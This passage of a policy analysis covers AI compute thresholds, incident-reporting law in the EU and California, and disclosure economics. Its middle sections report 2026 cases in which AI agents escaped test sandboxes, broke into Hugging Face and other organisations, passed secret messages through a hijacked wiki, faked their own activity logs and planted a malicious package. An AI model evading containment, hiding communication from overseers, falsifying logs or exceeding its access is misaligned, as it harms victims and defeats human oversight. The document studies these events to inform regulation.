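None of these alternatives gives a regulator a simple, early signal about an individual model, so they seem better suited to adding duties than to replacing the computing threshold. A company-wide duty would probably add the most, because it could cover the techniques that keep a model's computation low.

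### The EU's review of its threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds, including 10^25 FLOP, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must take account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which don't require a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can block them. California's process is slower. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's definitions each year, but the Legislature has to enact them.

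In July 2025, before the duty took effect, independent experts who had helped draft the code of practice called on the Commission to raise the threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local companies. France had an interest in the change because Epoch's list includes two models from the Paris company Mistral, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

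That October the Commission's research centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), in which outside experts proposed reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously. In February 2026 an internal Commission note made the threshold review a priority for the year but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission therefore seems more likely to change the threshold number than to develop a trigger based on capabilities.

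Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a new one since.

Some in the industry have proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would match the American rules. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical estimate, two would have met that threshold. GPT-4.5, released only months before the list ends, would have been excluded because Epoch estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office would have far fewer companies to supervise, but it would lose early notice of models like DeepSeek-V3's successors if they were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

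The choice is difficult partly because the same threshold determines both who must file a notice, which costs almost nothing, and who takes on the Act's safety duties, which can be expensive. The case for raising the threshold rests mostly on the cost of those duties. The EU could keep the threshold for notices at 10^25 and set a higher one for the safety duties, though this would probably require amending the Act, because Articles 52 and 55 cover the same class of models.

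## Did the reporting rules work in the AI incidents of 2026?

An authority can use a computing threshold to learn that a large model is coming, but it needs incident reports to learn what the model does afterwards. The first serious cases for the reporting rules came in 2026, when *AI agents* (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into other organisations' systems. The EU and California both had reporting duties in force by then.

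### The duties to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also document the incidents and, where appropriate, inform national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) lists them as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

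Developers that have signed the code of practice, as OpenAI has in full, have firmer deadlines. They have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model played a part. The Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that signed the code may have promised to report a break-in that the Act doesn't clearly cover.

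In California, SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours, a deadline that an analysis for the California State Assembly also describes. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
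- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain it through a records request.

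New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York sets a tighter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois expressly regulates the development of models as well as their release, but its main disclosure duties begin at release, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

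Nearly all of these triggers require harm that has already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Of the state laws' four categories, only the one about deception covers a near miss.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and now calls Internal Model 1. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

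The company gave most of the dates below in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents during training | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Staff see agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that agents caused | OpenAI's security staff |
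| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from its own monitoring |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

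The people who dealt with the outage on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen such messages weeks earlier. They inadvertently deleted the messages while repairing the affected system, then restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI has since said that its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face if it had been running on these tests.

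Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. By its own count it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it published its account on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, then, the police had a complaint about an unknown attacker that only OpenAI had the records to identify.

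At first, the companies' accounts differed greatly in how much detail they gave. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) compared them at the end of July. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, which was more damaging than its earlier bullet points. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and that the agents had also got into other companies' systems.

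Two research organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had limited the period the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. Both versions leave out May, when staff first saw the signs, and the days after 13 July, when OpenAI discovered what had happened. The researchers also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated. The analysis therefore gives the public an independent account of the agents' actions, but OpenAI is still the only source for what its staff did.

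### When the European Commission heard

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office and also announced it publicly. On 31 July a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before publishing anything about their incidents, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

The Commission's AI Office probably knew the essentials at most about a day before the public, because OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face hack on 20 July and announced the link on 21 July. Other EU institutions may have had no warning. Article 55 requires reports to go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to pass them to the European Parliament. A member of the Parliament could fairly complain about learning of the hack from a company's blog post when the AI Office already had a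 report.

Whether OpenAI reported promptly depends on the date you count from. The code of practice gave it five days from 20 July, and it reported well within that deadline. Counting from what its staff saw in late May, the report took more than seven weeks. But in May OpenAI knew of no outsider the agents had harmed, and neither the Act nor the code clearly requires a report when a model merely gets onto the internet.

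The first reports didn't satisfy the Commission. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, as Uuk describes. If the companies had reported every incident, the Commission should have been able to answer the first question from its own files.

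### Does the AI Act cover a model nobody has released?

The Commission's investigation is the first test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from a European policy think tank, applies this exemption to the July hack. OpenAI was testing the unreleased main model internally, so the duty to report incidents probably didn't apply. Lawyers quoted by Constantin make the same point about testing in general.

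Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, but that the Act may not require a report next time.

One basis for their conclusion is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* emphasises. OpenAI therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says the internal model's agents were behind most of the intrusion, but Sol's agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Because Sol was already on the market, testing it wasn't testing before release. This argument seems strong, but it would have failed if the internal model had acted alone.

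A second basis is the Commission's practice of counting all versions from one pre-training run as a single model. If Internal Model 1 came from the same run as Sol, the Commission could say that it was already on the market, even if OpenAI gave it a new name. OpenAI describes the two as "comparable in scale", which doesn't establish whether they share a run, but the Commission can ask. A model from a new pre-training run would still be outside the Act until release, and such models are likely to be the most capable.

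Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house. Under recital 97 of the Act, a provider's duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to run its public chatbot would have trouble claiming this exemption. It is harder to argue that the exemption excludes a research model that was taking a hacking test, though the theft of private data might affect someone's rights.

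Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it probably does not cover OpenAI's agents, which attacked a real company while OpenAI was trying to keep them contained. On that reading, a developer whose containment failed would be better protected from the Act than one that planned a careful field trial. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that, but a court might still feel bound by the wording.

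Even if the Act covers the model, the incident had to be reported only if it was serious. The agents took credentials and some private data, and Hugging Face had to contain and repair the damage. Whether that amounts to serious harm to property is debatable. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle either question, because the Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company might report without being sure it had to.

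### Did the state laws require a report?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the answer was "arguably" no. The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. That rules out the three categories based on harm and leaves the one on deception, which applies only if an incident meets several conditions at once.

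This reporting rule applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence of deception is stronger now. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, and it would be difficult to argue that falsifying a log isn't a deceptive technique.

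The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a sealed environment and apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company, so the incident seems to meet this condition too.

The most doubtful condition is that the incident show a *materially increased catastrophic risk*. Arnold and Llerena observed that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that the abilities of current models make loss of control possible, which a prosecutor could quote. In July, though, the company would have had to decide whether to report before it had finished finding out what the agents had done. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer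 in this position needs the information a report is supposed to produce before it can know whether a report is due.

California has accepted the narrow reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later said SB 53 isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion soon after the disclosure. Other developers can now cite the state's view if they decide not to report a similar escape.

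Cal OES might have learned about the agents another way, through the confidential summaries of internal risk, which large developers must update "as appropriate", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Outsiders can't tell whether any summary mentioned the agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

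New York's law could not have helped, since it was not yet in force.

### Anthropic, the German wiki and RubyGems

Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. A model Anthropic was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In one example from *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local. The Commission says Anthropic told it first, but it is unclear whether that was a formal incident report.

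OpenAI was less forthcoming about two episodes from the spring. In one, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered it. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, which PYMNTS notes was only after Reuters had reported it. According to The Next Web, the company's leaders had known for weeks.

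Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed in September that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv may have been relying on its coverage from earlier in the month, before the report arrived. Regnier would not say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders can't judge whether it came "without undue delay".

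The other episode involved RubyGems, an online library of software packages. On 11 September, independent researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

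| Incident | How the public learned | Report to the AI Office | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim announced it and OpenAI later took responsibility | Yes, before OpenAI's announcement | Not reportable, according to Cal OES |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic announced it | Informed before publication, perhaps not formally | Not covered |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Yes, on an undisclosed date | Not covered |
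| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September | No sign of a report |

The legal duty didn't produce the first public account of any of these incidents, and it wasn't designed to, because reports to the AI Office are confidential. The Commission did learn of the two most damaging cases before the public, and it gained a basis for asking further questions. But OpenAI had already decided to go public about Hugging Face, and the intrusion had been in the news for days. The duty would have been most useful in the cases that OpenAI was keeping to itself, but in those the Commission seems to have received either a late report or none.

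Voluntary disclosure provided most of the detail, including facts that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the signs its staff had seen in May. No reporting law would have required the 37-page account that OpenAI published. But the account came after Hugging Face had exposed the break-in and California's attorney general had begun to investigate, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have disclosed without that pressure. The attorney general later alleged that OpenAI had made public only about a third of its losses of control, which suggests that its voluntary account was far from complete.

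Outsiders found the cases that neither legally required reports nor the company's own disclosures had revealed, because the agents had left traces on public websites. An agent that stays within its developer's own network leaves no traces that outside researchers can find. This was the situation at OpenAI in late May, and nobody outside the company appears to have known about those signs until it disclosed them.

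### Proposed changes

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, two years after opposing the stricter SB 1047. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. The proposal would also require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

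This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, and probably Anthropic's incidents. It includes conduct that *could* compromise information, so an incident could be reportable before anything was stolen. It probably wouldn't cover the German wiki incident, where the agents seem to have taken nothing confidential. It also wouldn't cover agents that defeat only their own developer's controls, as OpenAI's did for weeks before they reached an outside company. Reports of those early failures are the ones that could warn a regulator in time.

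Arnold and Llerena would go further, having developers report model theft and loss of control even if no harm follows, along with any unexpected event that reveals dangerous abilities or a security failure. To limit the burden, they suggest that most reports could be periodic and that a company in an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. They would also let an agency adjust the categories as it learns, and investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

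If California had required a report within 15 days whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, a report on the activity that OpenAI's staff saw in late May would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The rule might still not have prevented the intrusion. The team that saw the signs would have had to recognise them as reportable, and the company's security leaders didn't learn their significance until later. Cal OES would also have needed someone who understood the report, and SB 53 gives it no power to halt a test.

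Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have uncovered problems that staff saw but didn't pass on. Newsom's office answered that lawmakers had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. The FRONTIER Act puts a condition similar to SB 53's on reports of deception, so unless its sponsors change that, a federal law could create the same uncertainty.

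In Europe, part of the debate has moved from reporting to liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. They discussed, among other things, harm that a model causes during testing, before it goes on sale. Liability would let victims such as Hugging Face claim for their losses whether or not the developer had a duty to report, but they would still need to know whose agent had attacked them.

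On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for its own reporting of *misalignment*, its term for models acting in ways their developers didn't intend, and disclosed further cases. The framework is meant to speed up reporting, but OpenAI can change it at will.

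## When does a developer gain by staying silent?

OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, and much of what the public knows about advanced AI comes from information that companies chose to disclose. Economists have long studied why companies volunteer information, including information that makes them look bad. Their models help predict when a company will stay silent and whether a legal duty would change its decision.

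### Why companies disclose without a duty

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why customers should treat silence as bad news. Suppose ten developers have each tested their model for safety, and their scores are 1 through 10. Publishing a score costs nothing, and customers can check that it is genuine. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model has the average score, 5.5. Developers with a 6 or more would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent developers then falls to 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score is silent, and customers can work out its score.

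Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it happens only if customers care about the score. Someone who wants help writing software has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to break into a stranger's computers, so a developer that keeps quiet about that risk may lose no sales.

Silence also becomes more attractive if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each developer the equivalent of two points. Those with a 6 or more still publish. The other five average 3, and the developer with a 5 would also be left with the equivalent of 3 if it published. It gains nothing by publishing, so half the developers stay silent. In AI, the largest cost may be giving competitors useful information.

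Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One reason is that outsiders may not know whether managers have anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but another ten developers have never tested their models, and customers can't tell these developers from those hiding a bad score. Once everyone with a 5 or more has published, the 14 silent developers average about 4.6, because the untested models are ordinary on the whole. The developer with a 4 now does better by staying silent.

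The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 resemble this case. Until Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, nobody could fault the companies for staying silent, because outsiders didn't know there was anything to report.

A developer may also be unsure how people will react. A model's strong hacking skills might alarm a regulator but attract customers who test their own defences. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that uncertainty about what an audience wants can be a reason to say nothing. They also cite a study in which the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, so silence isn't always a sign of bad news.

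*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that holds verified evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 28% of the less advanced laboratories with such evidence warn the public, compared with 18% of the advanced ones.

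Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and there is little real evidence. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". That suggests competitors see such warnings partly as advertisements, but Ding points out that public records can't establish whether this one changed OpenAI's release schedule.

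### The choice under a notification duty

A legal duty adds a penalty for silence. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed how people respond when they can report their own harmful acts to the authorities. Someone who reports pays a known amount, r. If they don't report, the authority examines them with probability p, and they pay a larger penalty, s, if it finds them out. They report if

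r ≤ p × s

and stay silent if r is larger. The authority can therefore get people to report by setting r no higher than the penalty they would expect on average if they kept quiet. It then saves money, because it doesn't have to examine those who have reported. Reporting is even more attractive to people who dislike risk, since it replaces a gamble with a certain cost.

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large model has usually done nothing wrong, so it pays no fine. The same comparison still applies, but r is now the burden that follows from filing, mainly the legal work, the regulator's questions and the safety duties the developer might otherwise have avoided.

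A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of 3% under the AI Act, or €300 million. If notifying would cost it €50 million in total, it would break even when the chance of discovery is 50/300, or one in six. If the chance is lower, silence is cheaper on average.

| Illustrative case | Cost of notifying | Cost if discovered | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
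| Maximum fine | €50 million | €300 million | 1 in 6 |
| Maximum fine, and the developer must also meet the cost it tried to avoid | €50 million | €350 million | 1 in 7 |
| Fine of a third of the maximum | €50 million | €100 million | 1 in 2 |
| Maximum fine, but notifying brings no safety duties | €1 million | €300 million | 1 in 300 |

The second case is closer to the EU's rules, because the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, whether or not the provider filed. The choice of case makes little difference to the result, though. The size of the fine matters more, and a developer that expects a lenient fine might stay silent even with a 40% chance of discovery.

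In the last case, almost any risk of discovery makes filing worthwhile. This is another reason to separate the notice from the safety duties. A developer would then have very little to gain by hiding a model, although it might still worry that a notice would attract attention.

Small fines greatly weaken the incentive to report. If omitting a report saved a Californian developer more than $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be less than the saving, even if discovery were certain. Executives have other reasons to comply. Many people obey the law without calculating, and a company caught hiding a model could lose customers, staff and the goodwill of officials. If the developer in the example expected a scandal to cost it another €500 million, a lower chance of discovery would be enough to make it file.

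Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some people don't report. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, or not realise that the law covers them, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Others know from their own circumstances that the authorities are unlikely to catch them. A developer that underestimates its training computation may likewise not realise that the law covers it, while one that keeps a model in-house has good reason to think that nobody will find it.

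It also matters whether the authority already knows that something happened. The police often know about a crime and only have to find out who did it, so a confession ends the search. The Hugging Face intrusion was such a case for the five days between the victim's announcement and OpenAI's. A missing notice is much harder to pursue, because the Commission may not suspect that the model exists.

### Publicity and the chance of discovery

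The chance of discovery, treated so far as a single number, depends greatly on how a developer plans to use its model. A company that plans to advertise its model will almost certainly reveal it, but one that plans to use it only in its own research may be able to hide it for years.

Suppose ten developers have the same costs as the one in the example, and all are subject to a duty that clearly covers internal models (the AI Act may not). Eight plan a public launch. Each would expect to pay close to €300 million if it didn't notify, so all eight notify. The other two plan to keep their models in-house and put the chance of discovery at 5%. Each would expect to pay only €15 million if it stayed silent, €35 million less than if it notified.

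The authority would receive eight notices, all about models the public would have heard of anyway. Those notices would still have some value, because they can arrive months before a launch. But the duty would fail for the two hidden models, which the authority would have no other way of learning about.

A developer planning a launch might also file late to delay the safety duties. This would be risky, because once the model was public, the Commission could ask when training began and compare the answer with the date of the notice.

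A duty to notify can add the most among companies that would not announce a model but doubt they could keep it secret. Training at this scale involves large data centres, suppliers and many employees, and any supplier or employee might talk. If such a company puts the chance of discovery at one in four, the expected fine is €75 million, so it files a notice about a model the authority might otherwise never have heard of.

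The authority could get the two silent developers to notify by cutting each one's cost of notifying below €15 million, or by raising the chance of discovery above one in six. It could raise that chance by, for example, paying whistleblowers, an incentive that *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) discusses. The power to demand documents wouldn't help much on its own because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, regulators can use it only if they already know what to ask for and whom to ask.

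### Evidence on self-reporting

The best-studied example comes from American environmental law. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives some penalties for companies that discover, report and correct their own violations. Using a comprehensive data set on the policy, Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, since enforcement raises the expected penalty for staying silent and immunity reduces the penalty for reporting.

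*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, published in 2006, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased self-reporting. It compared all 551 companies that reported a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that the authorities caught violating environmental law in the same period.

The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. If inspectors caught many of the companies in the second group, that group would have been inspected unusually often, which could hide any effect on those that reported themselves. The effect may also be real but small, or it may depend on the kind of enforcement.

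The 2006 study also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, and that they were more likely to use it for failures to file required reports than for more serious breaches involving emissions or permits. If AI developers behave the same way, regulators will hear mostly from the largest ones, and more about late paperwork than about dangerous failures.

Companies that report their own violations seem to behave better afterwards, at least in some cases. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. An earlier version of the paper found fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution at such facilities, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean past records. Facilities with a history of problems showed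 no such improvement, so a regulator could make a mistake by relaxing its scrutiny of every company that filed. According to *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short found that regulators can help companies keep their promises to police themselves, and that close monitoring seems to work better than threats.

The Audit Policy differs from an AI notification duty because it is voluntary and mostly concerns past violations. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, including reports of adverse reactions to vaccines. The experts suggest that reporting may work better when the reporters share an interest in tracking a risk, or when the law protects those who report. AI developers may share an interest in hearing about a flaw in software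 they all use, but they have much less interest in telling anyone about their own models' escapes.

### Confidential reports and public warnings

A duty to notify the regulator confidentially could reduce what developers tell the public. A company that has informed the regulator may feel it has acted responsibly and needn't say more, and officials may prefer to deal with the matter quietly. Academics, competitors and possible victims would then know less, even though the regulator knew more.

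A developer is unlikely to stay silent about a product launch, because a confidential notice attracts no customers. The risk of silence is greater for findings that would embarrass the developer or otherwise harm it if published.

Ding's model suggests that a confidential channel can sometimes lead to more public warnings. When Ding adds one to the numerical example, the share of advanced laboratories that report a dangerous finding to anyone rises from 18% to 31%. About a third of those reports are private, but the share that warn the public still rises, to 21%. Among less advanced laboratories, the share that warn the public rises from 28% to 33%.

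This happens because the rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%. If it reacted more often, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories without a lead, and the rival would gain nothing by speeding up.

The result assumes that private reports never reach the rival and that laboratories choose freely whether and where to report. If reporting were mandatory, defenders might already have the confidential report, so a public warning would protect fewer additional people and a developer would have less reason to issue one. On the other hand, the developer would already have done the work of verifying the finding.

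Forcing developers to publish every such finding could be worse than either. In Ding's example, a rival that saw every finding would know that 70% came from advanced laboratories, which is enough to make it speed up every time. This supports sending sensitive findings to an authority first, but it doesn't justify keeping all of them secret permanently.

Events in 2026 don't settle whether displacement is a serious problem. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, so at least in those cases notifying the regulator didn't replace public disclosure. The German wiki case is harder to interpret because the Commission won't say when OpenAI reported it. If OpenAI did so before Reuters published the story, both the company and the regulator knew and neither told the public, which would be consistent with displacement.

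Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring a public document as well as a confidential one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) identifies what developers should disclose about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure in each category. The framework is meant for both public documents and private reports to regulators. For example, a developer could publish that it was using a new model for research and give the details of the model's security only to the regulator.

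### Duties that discourage testing

Companies can avoid having to report bad test results by not running the tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows how a duty to disclose can leave everyone, including the company, knowing less about a product's risks.

Suppose a safety test costs €3 million and has an even chance of a good or bad result. If customers see the result, a good one adds €10 million to the company's profit and a bad one reduces it by €8 million. If the law requires publication, the average gain from the results is €1 million, which is less than the cost of the test, so the company doesn't test.

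Now suppose the company may hide a bad result. Customers become a little suspicious of silence, which costs the company €1 million whether it has hidden a result or never tested. It gains €1.5 million on average by testing and loses €1 million by not testing, so it runs the test. Customers see a good result half the time, whereas under the compulsory rule they never see any result.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Their case for voluntary disclosure depends largely on the value of the extra good news it produces, which is less useful to a safety authority than bad news. Still, a company that tests and hides a bad result can fix a danger it would not have known about without testing.

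Biden's order and SB 53 both give developers a reason to avoid testing, because they require reports only on tests or assessments that developers have carried out. A duty to report dangerous discoveries could have the same effect, though developers have commercial reasons to run some tests. A company that wants to sell a model to security firms has to find out how well it can hack. It has less commercial reason to check whether the model would deceive its own staff.

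A computing trigger avoids this problem, because a developer has to plan its training computation whether or not it looks for dangers. For duties that depend on test results, the usual proposal is to make the tests compulsory too. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate how companies gather information, but doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. The AI Act's compulsory evaluations could leave similar gaps.

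Confidentiality should make developers less reluctant to test, because a bad result that only the authority sees doesn't drive customers away. Some reluctance remains, since the authority might demand changes or delay a launch. Confidentiality also makes displacement more likely, so lawmakers who keep test results secret to encourage testing have more reason to require some public account of the findings.

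## How do arms-control treaties make states declare what they have?

States have reported dangerous technology to one another for more than half a century, while laws that make AI developers report their models are only a few years old. A *declaration regime* is a treaty system that requires states to regularly report specified materials, facilities, weapons or activities. Officials judge a declaration by its *correctness* (whether its contents are true) and its *completeness* (whether it leaves anything out).

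### Accounting for nuclear material

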